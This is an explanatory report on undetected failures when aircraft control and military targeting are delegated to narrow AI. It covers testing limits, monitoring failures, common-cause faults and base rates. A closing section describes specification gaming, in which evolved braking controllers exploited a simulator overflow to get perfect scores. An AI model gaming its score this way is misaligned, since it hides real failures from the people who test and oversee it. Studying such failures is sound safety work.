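# Over-delegating safety-critical control to narrow AI: undetected failures in autonomous aircraft and targeting systems

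## What is delegated, and what it means to fail without detection

Aircraft and weapons increasingly depend on narrow AI, which is software that performs one bounded task, such as holding altitude or picking out vehicles in video, without understanding the task's purpose. The term here covers hand-written code as well as programs that learn from data, because much of aviation's accident record involves hand-written code, though many people reserve "AI" for programs that learn. Delegation means giving software the authority to act, or to select what others act on, without a fresh human judgment each time. Every autopilot is an example, and most such delegation works well. Problems arise when the software carries on with a task its designers defined wrongly, or with false data, and nobody responsible for it can tell.

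One of the clearest examples is the grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty in June 1995. The ship left Bermuda for Boston under autopilot, and within an hour the cable to its satellite-navigation antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, calculating the ship's position from its speed and heading without allowing for wind or current, and the autopilot kept steering by those positions. The only signs of the switch were a brief chirp and two small abbreviations on the receiver's screen. For a day and a half, the bridge display showed the ship on its planned route while the ship drifted about 17 miles off course, until it ran onto a shoal near Nantucket. A second receiver on the bridge, which used a different radio system, had the right position, but the officers did not compare the two.

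Although the autopilot worked properly throughout, this was almost a pure silent failure, which is a failure that produces no alarm and looks like normal operation to those responsible.

### The flight control loop

Flight control software runs a loop many times a second. Sensors measure such things as air pressure, acceleration and the angle of the airflow over the wing. The software combines these measurements into an estimate of the aircraft's state, which includes its height, speed and attitude. A control law then compares the estimate with the state the pilot or flight plan calls for and calculates a correction. Actuators, such as motors and hydraulic jacks, move the control surfaces to make the correction, and the sensors measure how the aircraft responds.

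In its simplest form the control law is

u = k(r − x̂)

where r is the wanted value, x̂ the estimate, k a fixed multiplier and u the command to the actuator. Note that the true state, x, appears nowhere in the formula. Suppose a faulty sensor makes the estimate too high by an amount b, so that x̂ = x + b. A loop in good order drives r − x̂ to zero, and the aircraft therefore settles at x = r − b. With a wanted height of 10,000 feet and a sensor error of 400 feet, it flies level at 9,600 feet, and any display that takes its figure from the same estimate reads 10,000. A better controller only holds the wrong height more exactly.

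Aircraft differ in how much of this loop software controls. With a basic autopilot, the pilot sets r and can disconnect the system at any moment. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's stick sends commands to the software, which may limit them. In an uncrewed aircraft, software runs the whole inner loop, and people set r only by specifying routes and tasks.

### The targeting sequence

Targeting runs more slowly and involves many more people. In outline, a military force finds possible targets, identifies them, prioritises them, approves an attack, strikes, and assesses the result. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, condenses published military doctrine into four phases: setting overall goals, drawing up target lists and choosing the means of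 attack, carrying out the mission, and assessing the attack. In practice the phases overlap and repeat, so the decision to use force against a particular person or building can begin well before anyone fires.

Software now does part of the work in most of these phases. Blanchard and Bruun think its use in setting overall goals is still largely an aspiration, but militaries reportedly already use it for target lists. In one method, the software nominates someone as a possible target if the data on their daily pattern of life resemble the data on people already under suspicion. During a mission, other programs track targets or indicate which weapon is available and suitable. After the mission, others help estimate the damage.

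Programs of this sort are decision-support systems, meaning software that finds, ranks or recommends targets for people who formally decide. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. It operates only in the mission phase. People still decide what to attack, but they do so earlier and in general terms, by setting a target profile (such as a type of radar signal) that the weapon's software matches against its sensor data. Such a system does not need machine learning, and some classifications include landmines.

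Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems differ in how an error leads to harm. If an autonomous weapon's software classifies a civilian as a combatant, an attack follows unless something prevents it, whereas if a decision-support system makes the same mistake, a person must first believe it and act on it. This human step sometimes provides a large margin of safety, but the software also shapes what the person looks at, and evidence it ranks low may get no attention. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation or overlook what it does not flag despite other available evidence, reduces the margin further.

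A system's category can also depend on how people use it. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator orders the engagement, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages the selected target by itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that configuration, rules of engagement and command arrangements can determine which kind of system it is. Changing the mode can therefore turn decision support into an autonomous weapon without changing the software's ability to tell one aircraft from another.

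### In, on and out of the loop

A human is in the loop when the system waits for their decision before each action, on the loop when the system acts unless they step in, and out of the loop when nobody can step in before the action takes effect. Decision-support systems keep a human in the loop, at least formally, while autonomous weapons leave the human on the loop or out of it.

These phrases leave open what the person can actually do. An operator in the loop who has ten seconds and only the software's information can stop an attack but has no independent basis for deciding whether to. An operator on the loop with a separate radar feed and a minute to spare may well be the better safeguard. Blanchard and Bruun write that safety measures for autonomous weapons have concentrated on limits set beforehand (types of target, duration, area) and on means of intervening, such as a kill switch.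 For decision support, they argue, the important safeguard is users' ability to challenge, correct or disregard the output.

### How different kinds of software go wrong

Hand-written automation follows rules that engineers set in advance, such as lowering the nose if the airspeed falls below a certain figure. A rule may be badly chosen, coded incorrectly, or based on a false assumption, for instance that two sensors never fail together. But reviewers can read the rule, and the same inputs will normally reproduce the same error, which helps investigators.

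A learned controller can replace the control law in the loop, but nobody writes its rules. Engineers usually define a numerical score, run the controller through many trials, mostly in simulation, and adjust the numbers inside a neural network to raise the score. The resulting controller may behave wrongly because the simulator differs from the real aircraft, or because the trials rarely covered some combinations of speed and attitude. It may also score well in a way the designers did not foresee and would not accept, which researchers call specification gaming. A reviewer cannot point to a single faulty line of code, because the behaviour arises from the network as a whole.

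An image classifier is trained on labelled photographs and then scores a new picture against each category on a list. Wrong labels or unrepresentative photographs will make it unreliable, and features that happened to accompany an object in training, such as desert sand around tanks, may do the same. A plain classifier also can't choose anything outside its list. If the categories are "tank", "truck" and "car" and the picture shows an ambulance, it still outputs one of the three, possibly with a high score.

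Blanchard and Bruun list other known weaknesses of military AI, including its opacity and its vulnerability to enemies who tamper with the data. They say that such systems fail in ways that users find highly unpredictable or barely perceptible, and that faults are sometimes noticed only after significant harm. Their judgment, based on published literature and consultation with experts, is a good reason to look for silent failures, but it includes no estimate of how often they happen.

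### Three routes to silent failure

A silent failure can begin with a wrong objective, a wrong input, or a situation nobody prepared the system for, and different people are in a position to notice each.

A system can have the wrong objective even when its sensors work and its software meets the specification, because the specification itself is wrong. For example, software that nominates targets by correlation calculates how closely a person resembles people already under suspicion, but the attacker needs to know whether that person is a lawful target. A driver or shopkeeper whose work follows the same pattern could score high on resemblance alone. An operator who checks whether the software ran correctly will find that it did. The people who wrote or reviewed the specification could have noticed the error beforehand. Afterwards, only someone who compares the outcome with the purpose can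 notice it, and for an air strike that means finding out who was there.

On the Royal Majesty and in the example of the 400-foot error, an input was wrong, although the objective and the control law were sound. A crew member looking out of the window, a technician testing the sensor, or a program comparing it with a sensor of another type could notice the error, because each has an independent measurement. Two altimeters that draw on the same pressure port are not independent, so they will agree even when a blockage makes both wrong. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards at once because they share an input, an assumption or a design. Human supervisors can fail in this way too, if their screens show only the software's own estimate.

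Finally, the objective and the data can both be correct while the situation lies outside the operational design domain, the range of conditions for which engineers designed and tested the system. An aircraft might meet a kind of icing that nobody simulated, or a classifier trained on images of open country might be used over a city. To notice this, someone has to know both the system's limits and the current situation. Engineers tend to know the limits and operators tend to know the situation, so it's quite possible that nobody knows both.

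Run-time assurance is a partial answer. It uses an independent monitor to watch a complex controller in operation and override it before it breaks a set limit. The monitor needs only a limit, such as a minimum height above the ground, and a trustworthy measurement to compare with it, so it can work without detecting that a situation is unfamiliar. If the monitor relies on the same faulty sensor as the controller, it will miss the fault too.

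The routes can also overlap. The classifier that labels an ambulance as a truck is working outside its operating conditions, and any program that uses the label receives a wrong input.

### Compared with what?

Over-delegation means delegating more authority than the available means of detecting and correcting errors can support. Establishing it requires showing that the arrangement with the software does worse than the realistic alternative. Software mistakes alone are not enough evidence, since people also misread altimeters and misidentify vehicles.

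A crude model helps to show what the comparison depends on. Let N be the number of decisions, p the chance that any one of them is wrong, and d the chance that someone or something catches the error in time. The expected number of uncorrected errors is then

N × p × (1 − d)

Replacing human analysts with more accurate software can let more errors through if reviewers are less likely to catch the software's mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that analysts misidentify 5% of objects and their colleagues catch 80% of those mistakes, so 1% of all objects end up mislabelled. If software misidentifies only 2% of objects, but its mistakes look like normal operation and reviewers catch only a quarter of them, 1.5% end up mislabelled.

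The number of errors also grows with N. If software lets a staff examine ten times as many targets and the rate of uncorrected error stays the same, there will be ten times as many errors. The model also treats each error as a separate event, but a software fault may recur on every aircraft that runs the same version. Human errors probably vary more, although shared training and orders give them common causes too.

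None of this proves that software does worse than people. Advocates of decision-support software expect it to make human decisions better, faster and more consistent, and Blanchard and Bruun report suggestions that it could improve estimates of civilian harm, partly by mapping critical infrastructure. A person may have no time to respond to a fast missile, in which case the alternative to delegation is a missed interception. The difficulty is d, because errors that nobody catches tend not to enter the records from which analysts estimate p. A low rate of known error may therefore reflect good software or poor detection.

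### What is flying and in service in late 2026

Autopilots and fly-by-wire controls, almost all of which run hand-written software, have been routine in airliners for decades. Patriot batteries and decision-support systems such as the US military's Maven Smart System are also in service. Uncrewed fighters are newer. The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are jet-powered, semi-autonomous aircraft that will fly alongside crewed fighters such as the F-35 and take on some of the risk pilots would otherwise face.

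In June 2026 the Air Force ordered two types of aircraft into production, General Atomics' FQ-42A and Anduril's FQ-44A, according to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026). It expects to buy more than 150 by the end of the decade and roughly 1,000 eventually. It has not yet chosen the primary supplier of the software that will operate them, and plans to do so by summer 2027. Three of the six companies in the pool have begun competing head-to-head. A government-owned architecture allows the Air Force to move software from one type of aircraft to another. This avoids dependence on a single vendor, but engineers will have to establish the operating conditions again for each type.

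Weapons tests have moved quickly. In July a YFQ-44A fired an inert AIM-120, an air-to-air missile, at a simulated target. Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026) describes this as the service's first live-fire test with these aircraft. At the end of November Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, reported that the General Atomics aircraft had fired an AIM-120 from its internal weapons bay, a first for a drone of this class. Carrying missiles inside keeps the radar signature small. The November target was also digital, as Stassis (2026) noted in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*. The YFQ-42A had returned to flight in May, after an autopilot miscalculation of weight and centre of gravity destroyed one aircraft in April, according to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing*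 (2026). These firings are evidence that the aircraft can carry out a command and release the weapon, but not that they can tell a hostile aircraft from a friendly one.

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that CCA "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that the decision to release a weapon remains exclusively with a human operator. In the same release, General Dale White, who manages the programme, says that the aircraft can run the weapon sequence autonomously within parameters that a pilot defines. The two statements are compatible if the human decides and the software executes. According to Anduril's description of the July test, quoted in TWZ's *YFQ-44A Fury Fighter Drone Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*, the company's Lattice software took in a target track, an operator tasked the aircraft to engage,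 and the aircraft fired. The operator therefore made the decision based on a track that had come through the software. Whether an operator in that position could recognise a false track depends on what other information they have about the target.

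## Theory: why testing and human monitoring both have limits

Arithmetic partly determines whether testers can find a fault in advance and whether an operator recognises the false track it produces. Engineers and psychologists worked out most of the arguments about both problems in the 1980s and early 1990s, mainly for hand-written software. These arguments concern both p, the chance of an error, and d, the chance of catching it.

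### Test time

Civil aviation's usual target for critical systems is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite an estimate that even if a system met this target, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. That estimate is for a single system, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

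The case against confirming such a rate by testing has three premises: the software fails at random at some constant rate λ per hour, the tests resemble real operation, and the testers have no other evidence about λ. The chance of seeing no failures in t hours is then e^(−λt). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, testers need a run so long that software failing at rate λ would have had only a 5% chance of getting through it:

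e^(−λt) = 0.05, so t ≈ 3/λ

Testing would need about 3 billion hours without a failure to demonstrate a failure rate of one per billion hours. A thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to accumulate that.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testers should expect to wait for one failure. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission, the expected wait is about 114,000 years with ten copies on test, and about 114 years with ten thousand.

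Fixing faults as they appear doesn't help nearly enough, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first and the rare ones remain. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the total test time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the debugging records of six experimental programs and estimated that finding the last bug that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

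Military systems often have looser safety requirements. To be 95% confident that an uncrewed fighter's control software will cause fewer than one aircraft loss per 100,000 flying hours, an air force needs 300,000 hours without a loss. If 150 aircraft fly 300 hours a year each (an assumed figure), that takes between six and seven years. Strictly, the count of hours must restart from zero after every change to the software, since a repair can introduce a new fault.

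The best reply is that nobody relies on testing alone. Engineers also know how they designed the software, how earlier products from the same process performed, and sometimes what they have proved mathematically about the new one. Some software is extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year. Their argument is consistent with this because it concerns what engineers can know in advance, and a system can be far safer than anyone can demonstrate.

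They nevertheless find that the other evidence adds little at these extreme levels. If a development method has succeeded in all n attempts, an observer who began with no opinion should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten attempts, the chance that the next product falls short is still about 8%. A proof covers a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Combining several kinds of evidence raises confidence only modestly.

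The reply works better for systems that have moderate reliability targets or act only occasionally. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Butler and Finelli also allow an exception for a system that receives one input a day. If each test takes a tenth of a second, testing such a system to their strict standard takes about 16 months. An emergency system with a target of one failure per 10,000 demands must handle about 30,000 realistic test demands without a failure, which is often practical.

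Design evidence and service history probably do less to show that learned software is reliable than they do for ordinary programs. This is an inference from conditions that Littlewood and Strigini set out for ordinary programs. A service record supports a new version only to the extent that it resembles the old one. They knew of no convincing way to measure that similarity even for hand-written code, and retraining can change every number in a neural network. They also warn that a record from one environment does not predict reliability in another. Reviewers also can't check a neural network by reading its rules, as they could with hand-written code.

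Simulation gives learned software an advantage, at least in hours logged. A hundred thousand simulated aircraft running at ten times real speed would log 3 billion hours in 125 days. But those hours are evidence of how the software performs in the simulated world, and a program has to judge whether each flight went well. If that program has the same mistaken objective as the controller, it will count the resulting failures as successes.

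### Safeguards that fail together

Since no single check is good enough, engineers and commanders usually combine several. If five people review each proposed target, and each independently misses 20% of errors, the chance that all five miss an error is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. But if 10% of the errors come from a record that all five trust, such as an out-of-date entry in a database of buildings, they all miss those errors and about 0.03% of the rest, for a total of about 10%. Adding fifty more reviewers who rely on the same record would make almost no difference.

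If each reviewer misses 20% overall, and half of those misses come from the shared record, the team as a whole still misses 10%. A manager who measured only individual accuracy could not tell this team from the one that misses 0.03%.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption on software. In multi-version (or N-version) programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and a voter accepts the majority answer. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program to decide from radar echoes whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared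 the results with those of a program they had tested much more heavily.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 127 expected if they had failed independently, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two cases, eight programs failed at once. Some students had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round. Others had forgotten that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Students at both universities made the shared mistakes, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of them.

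Programs can also fail together without containing the same mistake, because some cases are harder than others. Littlewood and Strigini explain that one program's failure on an input is evidence that the input is difficult. For example, suppose two programs each fail on 1% of cases. If all cases are equally hard, both fail together on 0.01%. If instead 2% of cases are hard, and each program independently fails on half of those and no others, both fail together on 0.5%, fifty times as often.

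Knight and Leveson acknowledged that their experiment was limited to one problem, short programs and student programmers. Critics said that a more disciplined process would have removed the shared faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that a NASA-led group, which included one of the critics, had reached the same conclusion about independence with 20 programs developed through a process much like the one the critics favoured.

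A stronger objection is that voting can be worthwhile even when failures are dependent. In the 1986 experiment, single programs failed on average 700 times per million cases, while groups of three failed only about 40 times. If failures had been independent, groups of three would have failed between one and two times per million. Voting therefore reduced the failure rate by a factor of roughly seventeen, but an engineer who assumed independence would have claimed a reduction of several hundredfold.

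In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the acceptance tests. These failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Having the programs vote in groups of three still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them. It appeared in all three programming languages and in agents from several vendors, so using different vendors does not ensure independent failures.

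When two programs give the same wrong answer, a voter detects no disagreement and raises no alarm, so shared faults can cause silent failures. Testing can't easily rule these faults out. Butler and Finelli consider two programs that each fail once per 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, both would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the true rate were a thousand times higher, or once in 10 million hours, engineers could test for 100 years and would most likely never see a joint failure.

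One way around the problem is to use safeguards that differ in kind. Littlewood and Rushby describe pairing a complex channel with one so simple that it may contain no faults. Suppose the complex channel fails on one demand in 10,000, and an assessor puts the chance that the simple one has any fault at one in 1,000. Multiplying the two gives an upper bound of one in 10 million on the chance that both fail on a given demand. Run-time assurance has a similar advantage, since a simple monitor is much easier to examine than the controller it monitors. The multiplication becomes unreliable if both channels share a sensor, or if the same misunderstanding in the specification affects both.

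### Rare targets

A detector can have a low error rate and still be wrong about most of what it flags. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 vehicles in an area are military, and the software flags 95% of the military vehicles and, by mistake, 5% of the civilian ones. On average, it flags 47.5 military vehicles and 497.5 civilian ones, or 545 in all. Only about 9% of the flagged vehicles are military.

The calculation requires only that targets are rare and that the false-alarm rate is not similarly low. Here the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.5% for even half the flags to be correct. Overall accuracy does not show this problem, because a program that never flagged anything would be correct about 99.5% of the vehicles.

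In practice, armed forces don't attack everything a detector flags, and they don't point it at random traffic. If intelligence narrows the search to places where 30% of vehicles are military, about 89% of the vehicles the same software flags will be military. Alternatively, a second check with the same error rates, applied to the original 545 flagged vehicles, raises the military share from 9% to 64%, and a third raises it to 97%. However, the three checks together miss about seven of the 50 military vehicles.

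But these improvements assume that the checks are independent. If a white van resembles a missile launcher from above, a second analyst looking at the same image may well make the same mistake as the software. A different source, such as a radio intercept or someone on the ground, is a much better check. The false-alarm rate also may not apply if it was measured in a different kind of place from where the force is using the software.

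Human analysts face the same base-rate problem, so it isn't an argument for using people instead. It is mainly a reason to ask how many innocent objects a system examines for each real target. Software tends to raise that ratio because it makes searching whole cities easy.

### The person left to monitor

All these checks eventually rely on a human supervisor. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why that supervisor is often a poor safeguard. Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote mostly about industrial plants, with some examples from cockpits. She starts from the premise that designers automate what they can and leave people an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks, usually including monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails.

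People monitor badly when almost nothing happens. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour. If a supervisor is alert for only the first half hour of a four-hour watch, and a fault is equally likely at any moment, seven faults in eight will come later. Attention actually fades more gradually, so this figure is only a rough guide. The usual remedy is to make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

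The supervisor may also be unable to judge the output. Organisations often install automation because it decides faster than a person or takes more factors into account. The person then cannot check each decision as it happens, and can only ask whether the result seems acceptable. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task". The problem is especially serious for a person reviewing targets that software has selected from more data than anyone could read.

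Taking over is also difficult because manual skills decay without use, as does the knowledge needed to diagnose a fault. If a system needs manual intervention once in 10,000 hours, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year will face this about once every twelve years. Pilots also need to know what the system has been doing. Bainbridge notes that plant operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process, whereas someone who takes over in an emergency has to act on very little information. The situation probably also demands more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong.

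She also explains how a control loop can hide a developing fault. An autopilot corrects for a slowly growing disturbance, such as ice on one wing, so the aircraft stays level and the pilot notices nothing until the autopilot can no longer compensate. She concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously", and that automation should monitor its own controls for unusual movements.

Bainbridge proposed several remedies, and they are the best reply to her own argument. Engineers can use alarms for routine monitoring, with further alarms to check the first ones. Operators can control the process by hand for part of each shift, or practise on simulators. When shutting down is cheap and safe, the system can do it automatically. For failures that develop within seconds, she recommended a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable,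 she argued, they should not build the process.

These remedies are sensible, but most have drawbacks. For instance, nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, and an aircraft cannot stop in mid-flight. Help from a computer can even make things worse. In one study Bainbridge mentions, operators still made the decisions themselves, so checking the computer only added to their workload. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends her idea to training, procedures and design, which can also enlarge the problems they are meant to solve. Bainbridge's paper is an argument with little data behind it, and experiments, including those on automation bias, are needed to measure the effect in any given cockpit or command post.

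### Normal accidents and high reliability

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued more generally in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that a system with two properties will sooner or later have a serious accident from a combination of small faults, however careful its staff. The first property is interactive complexity, which means that the system's parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot readily follow. The second is tight coupling, which means that one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from the structure of the system, even if they are rare.

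On this view, an extra safeguard can itself cause failures, because it adds new interactions. Ten components form 45 pairs that might affect each other, and twenty form 190. *Design for Validation* describes flight tests of an experimental F-16 that had three redundant computer channels to tolerate faults. It reports that most of the anomalies in flight came from design oversights in joining separately developed systems, and that many came from unexpected interactions between the unsynchronised channels and the software that managed the redundancy.

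Other scholars answered by studying organisations that run hazardous technology with very few accidents. *Machine Failing* (2024) summarises this high-reliability school, whose standard examples include the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers and submarines. Such organisations defer to whoever has the relevant expertise, work hard at learning from failures, and shift authority up or down the hierarchy as the situation requires. Some scholars have proposed the same model for managing autonomous weapons.

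The naval record is a serious objection to any claim that complexity makes disaster inevitable within a given period. It is less clear that the model transfers to silent failures, because everyone on deck sees a bad landing and the crew can learn from it, but a targeting staff can't learn from a mistaken strike if it never finds out whom it hit. *Machine Failing* also criticises the scope of both schools' analysis when applied to software-intensive military systems, and traces accidents to flaws in how militaries acquire and develop software, which can leave even an excellent crew with a fault that a contractor introduced years earlier.

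### One flaw across a fleet

Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) applies this kind of reasoning to weapons that choose their own targets. In a passage that Gizmodo quotes, he describes a weapon that keeps engaging the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition. If other weapons of the same type share the flaw, many could fail at once and possibly attack friendly forces. He lists hacking and manipulation by an enemy among the possible triggers.

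The danger depends more on whether failures happen together than on their average number. If each of 100 weapons has a 1% chance of attacking wrongly on a given day, and the failures are independent, an average of one weapon fails per day, and the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is less than one in ten million. If the whole 1% comes from a flaw that affects every weapon in the same conditions, the average is still one, but all 100 fail on one day in a hundred. A commander who has watched the fleet for a month without incident has learned little about which case applies.

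Defenders of such weapons can reply that safety reviews exist to find shared flaws before deployment. An article from NDU Press (2017), a US military publisher, argues that the existing joint weapons review, which considers operational necessity, risk and engineering reliability, can cover autonomous systems too. Uniformity also makes repairs easier, because once engineers understand a fault, one correction fixes every weapon. Both points are fair, but the review has to find a rare fault in advance with limited test time, and engineers can correct a fault only after somebody notices it. A force could reduce the danger by running different software on different weapons, but this would cost more, and Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs do not fail fully independently.

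These arguments can't establish how often such failures happen. The reviewers' joint miss rate is about 10% only because the example assumed that 10% of errors were in a shared record. If 0.1% were, the joint miss rate would be about 0.13%. The 9% figure for military vehicles also depends on an assumed false-alarm rate. Perrow's theory gives no rate, so decades without an accident would not refute it. Researchers need to observe actual systems and the people who supervise them to replace the assumed numbers with real ones.

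## Training experiments: optimisers that found methods nobody intended

Researchers can watch errors arise during training, where a computer produces a controller automatically and the process can be rerun. The software in this section was evolved or learned, not written by hand, and nearly all of it ran only in simulation. The experiments can therefore show how unintended methods (specification gaming) arise, but not how often they end up in working aircraft.

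### How a score becomes a controller

An optimiser is a program that searches for the controller with the best score. Designers give it a simulator, a formula for scoring each simulated trial, and some building blocks for the controller. In evolutionary search, the computer generates a population of random controllers and scores each one. It makes the next generation by copying the better ones with random changes and by swapping parts between them. Reinforcement learning adjusts a single controller, usually a neural network, so that actions that led to a higher score become more likely.

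Neither procedure refers to what the designers intended. The measured score of a controller c is

S(c) = V(c) + E(c)

where V is how well the controller does what the designers want, and E is the error in measuring this. The error may come from a formula that leaves something out or from a simulator that gets the physics wrong. The optimiser selects for a large S, and a large E raises S just as well as a large V does.

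Engineers who write controllers by hand have the same problem, but they try far fewer candidates. Suppose one controller in a million triggers a bug that gives it a high score. Someone who tries ten controllers has about one chance in 100,000 of hitting the bug, whereas a search that tries 16 million will hit it about 16 times and then copy the controllers that did. Real searches don't sample at random, and if partly exploiting the bug already raises the score a little, the search will tend to move towards exploiting it fully. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of such cases and reports that a loophole is often simpler to build than the intended solution.

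### Feldt's aircraft-arresting experiment

In 1997 Robert Feldt, a researcher at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, used evolutionary search to produce programs that stop aircraft as they land. The aircraft's hook catches a cable, which pulls tape off two drums, and a computer sets the brake pressure on the drums. *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) describes a system for a runway, although Lehman and colleagues, including Feldt, place it on an aircraft carrier.

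The aircraft in Feldt's paper weigh between 4,000 and 25,000 kg and arrive at 30 to 100 metres per second, with a kinetic energy of up to 88.1 million joules. The program receives the length of cable that has run out and the speed at which the drum is turning, and sets a new pressure every 10 metres. Nobody tells it the aircraft's mass, which is a large part of the difficulty. The average force needed to stop an aircraft of mass m and speed v in a distance d is

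F = mv² / 2d

*Forcing Software Diversity by Making Diverse Design Decisions* (Feldt, 1998) gives a target distance of 275 metres. To stop within that distance, the lightest and slowest aircraft needs an average force of about 6.5 kilonewtons (kN), and the most energetic needs about 320 kN. If the program applied 320 kN to a 4,000 kg aircraft, the pilot would decelerate at about 8g, which is above the 2.8g limit.

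Feldt scored the programs by penalties, so a perfect program would get zero. He penalised a program if the aircraft ran past 335 metres, the force in the cable or tape exceeded 360 kN, the pilot's deceleration exceeded 2.8g, or the force on the hook exceeded what the airframe could stand at that mass and speed. Any overrun incurred 80% of the maximum penalty, and the other 20% depended on how fast the aircraft was still moving when the tape ran out, so near misses were penalised less than hopeless attempts. The other three penalties worked similarly. These details come from the runs that Feldt published, and the 1997 runs may have differed.

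Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but Lehman and colleagues report that nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. A check of the evolutionary algorithm found no bug, so the simulator became the suspected cause. When the hook met the cable, the programs were creating a force too large for the computer to store, and the stored number rolled over to zero. (Similarly, a 16-bit counter can hold numbers up to 65,535 and records 65,536 as zero.) The simulator therefore sometimes registered no force on the aircraft, hook, cable or pilot, and gave a perfect score to commands that could have wrecked a real aircraft.

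Lehman and colleagues do not explain how an aircraft with no force on it stopped. Presumably the overflow affected only some steps of the calculation, or the simulator computed motion and stress separately.

The published runs suggest how well programs performed without exploiting loopholes. Feldt evolved 80 programs and tested each on 10,000 simulated landings. The best failed on 392, the worst on 3,609, and the average program on about 1,299. Feldt concluded in his doctoral thesis, *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability* (2002), that the task had been too hard for the algorithm. Near-perfect scores within a few generations were therefore hard to believe.

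### If the scores had been less suspicious

Feldt caught the error because the results were too good. If the overflow had occurred in only a few kinds of landing, and the best program had failed on 300 landings in 10,000 instead of 392, the result would have looked like ordinary progress, and most engineers would probably have accepted it.

A small advantage is also enough for the optimiser. Feldt (1999), in *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, reports that his system selected programs by tournaments of five, a method in which the computer draws five programs at random and the best of them reproduces. If one kind of program makes up a fraction p of the population and beats all the others, by however little, its share of the next generation is about

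p′ = 1 − (1 − p)⁵

An exploit that starts in one program in a thousand spreads to 0.5%, 2.5%, 12%, 46% and then 96% of programs in five generations. Mutation and swapping would slow this by breaking up some of the copies, but Feldt's runs lasted 200 generations. An exploit that wins by one point spreads as quickly as one that wins by a thousand, but only the larger margin is likely to make anyone suspicious.

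More testing might not have helped, because Feldt's 10,000 test landings used the same simulator as the training. He called the evaluation environment "a single point of failure". A simulator bug affects both training and testing, so it is a common-cause failure, as described earlier.

Feldt's 1999 paper shows how hard such results are to interpret. None of 400 evolved programs broke the cable limit, and Feldt took this as a hint that a weaker, cheaper cable might do. But a force calculation that overflowed to zero would have given the same result. His reading is more plausible, since many programs exceeded the hook limit, so the simulator was evidently registering large forces. Also, an average of 320 kN shared between two tapes is only about 160 kN each, well below the 360 kN cable limit. An engineer who skipped checks like these could buy a weaker cable because of a bug.

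The physics of braking offers a better safeguard than suspicion. Leaving aside air resistance and friction in the wheels, the highest force multiplied by the stopping distance must be at least as large as the aircraft's kinetic energy:

F_max × d ≥ ½mv²

If the simulator stops the most energetic aircraft in 275 metres and reports a peak force below 320 kN, the simulator is faulty. This check works whether the score is mediocre or perfect. However, someone must guess which physical law an exploit might break, and the check will miss exploits that break a different one.

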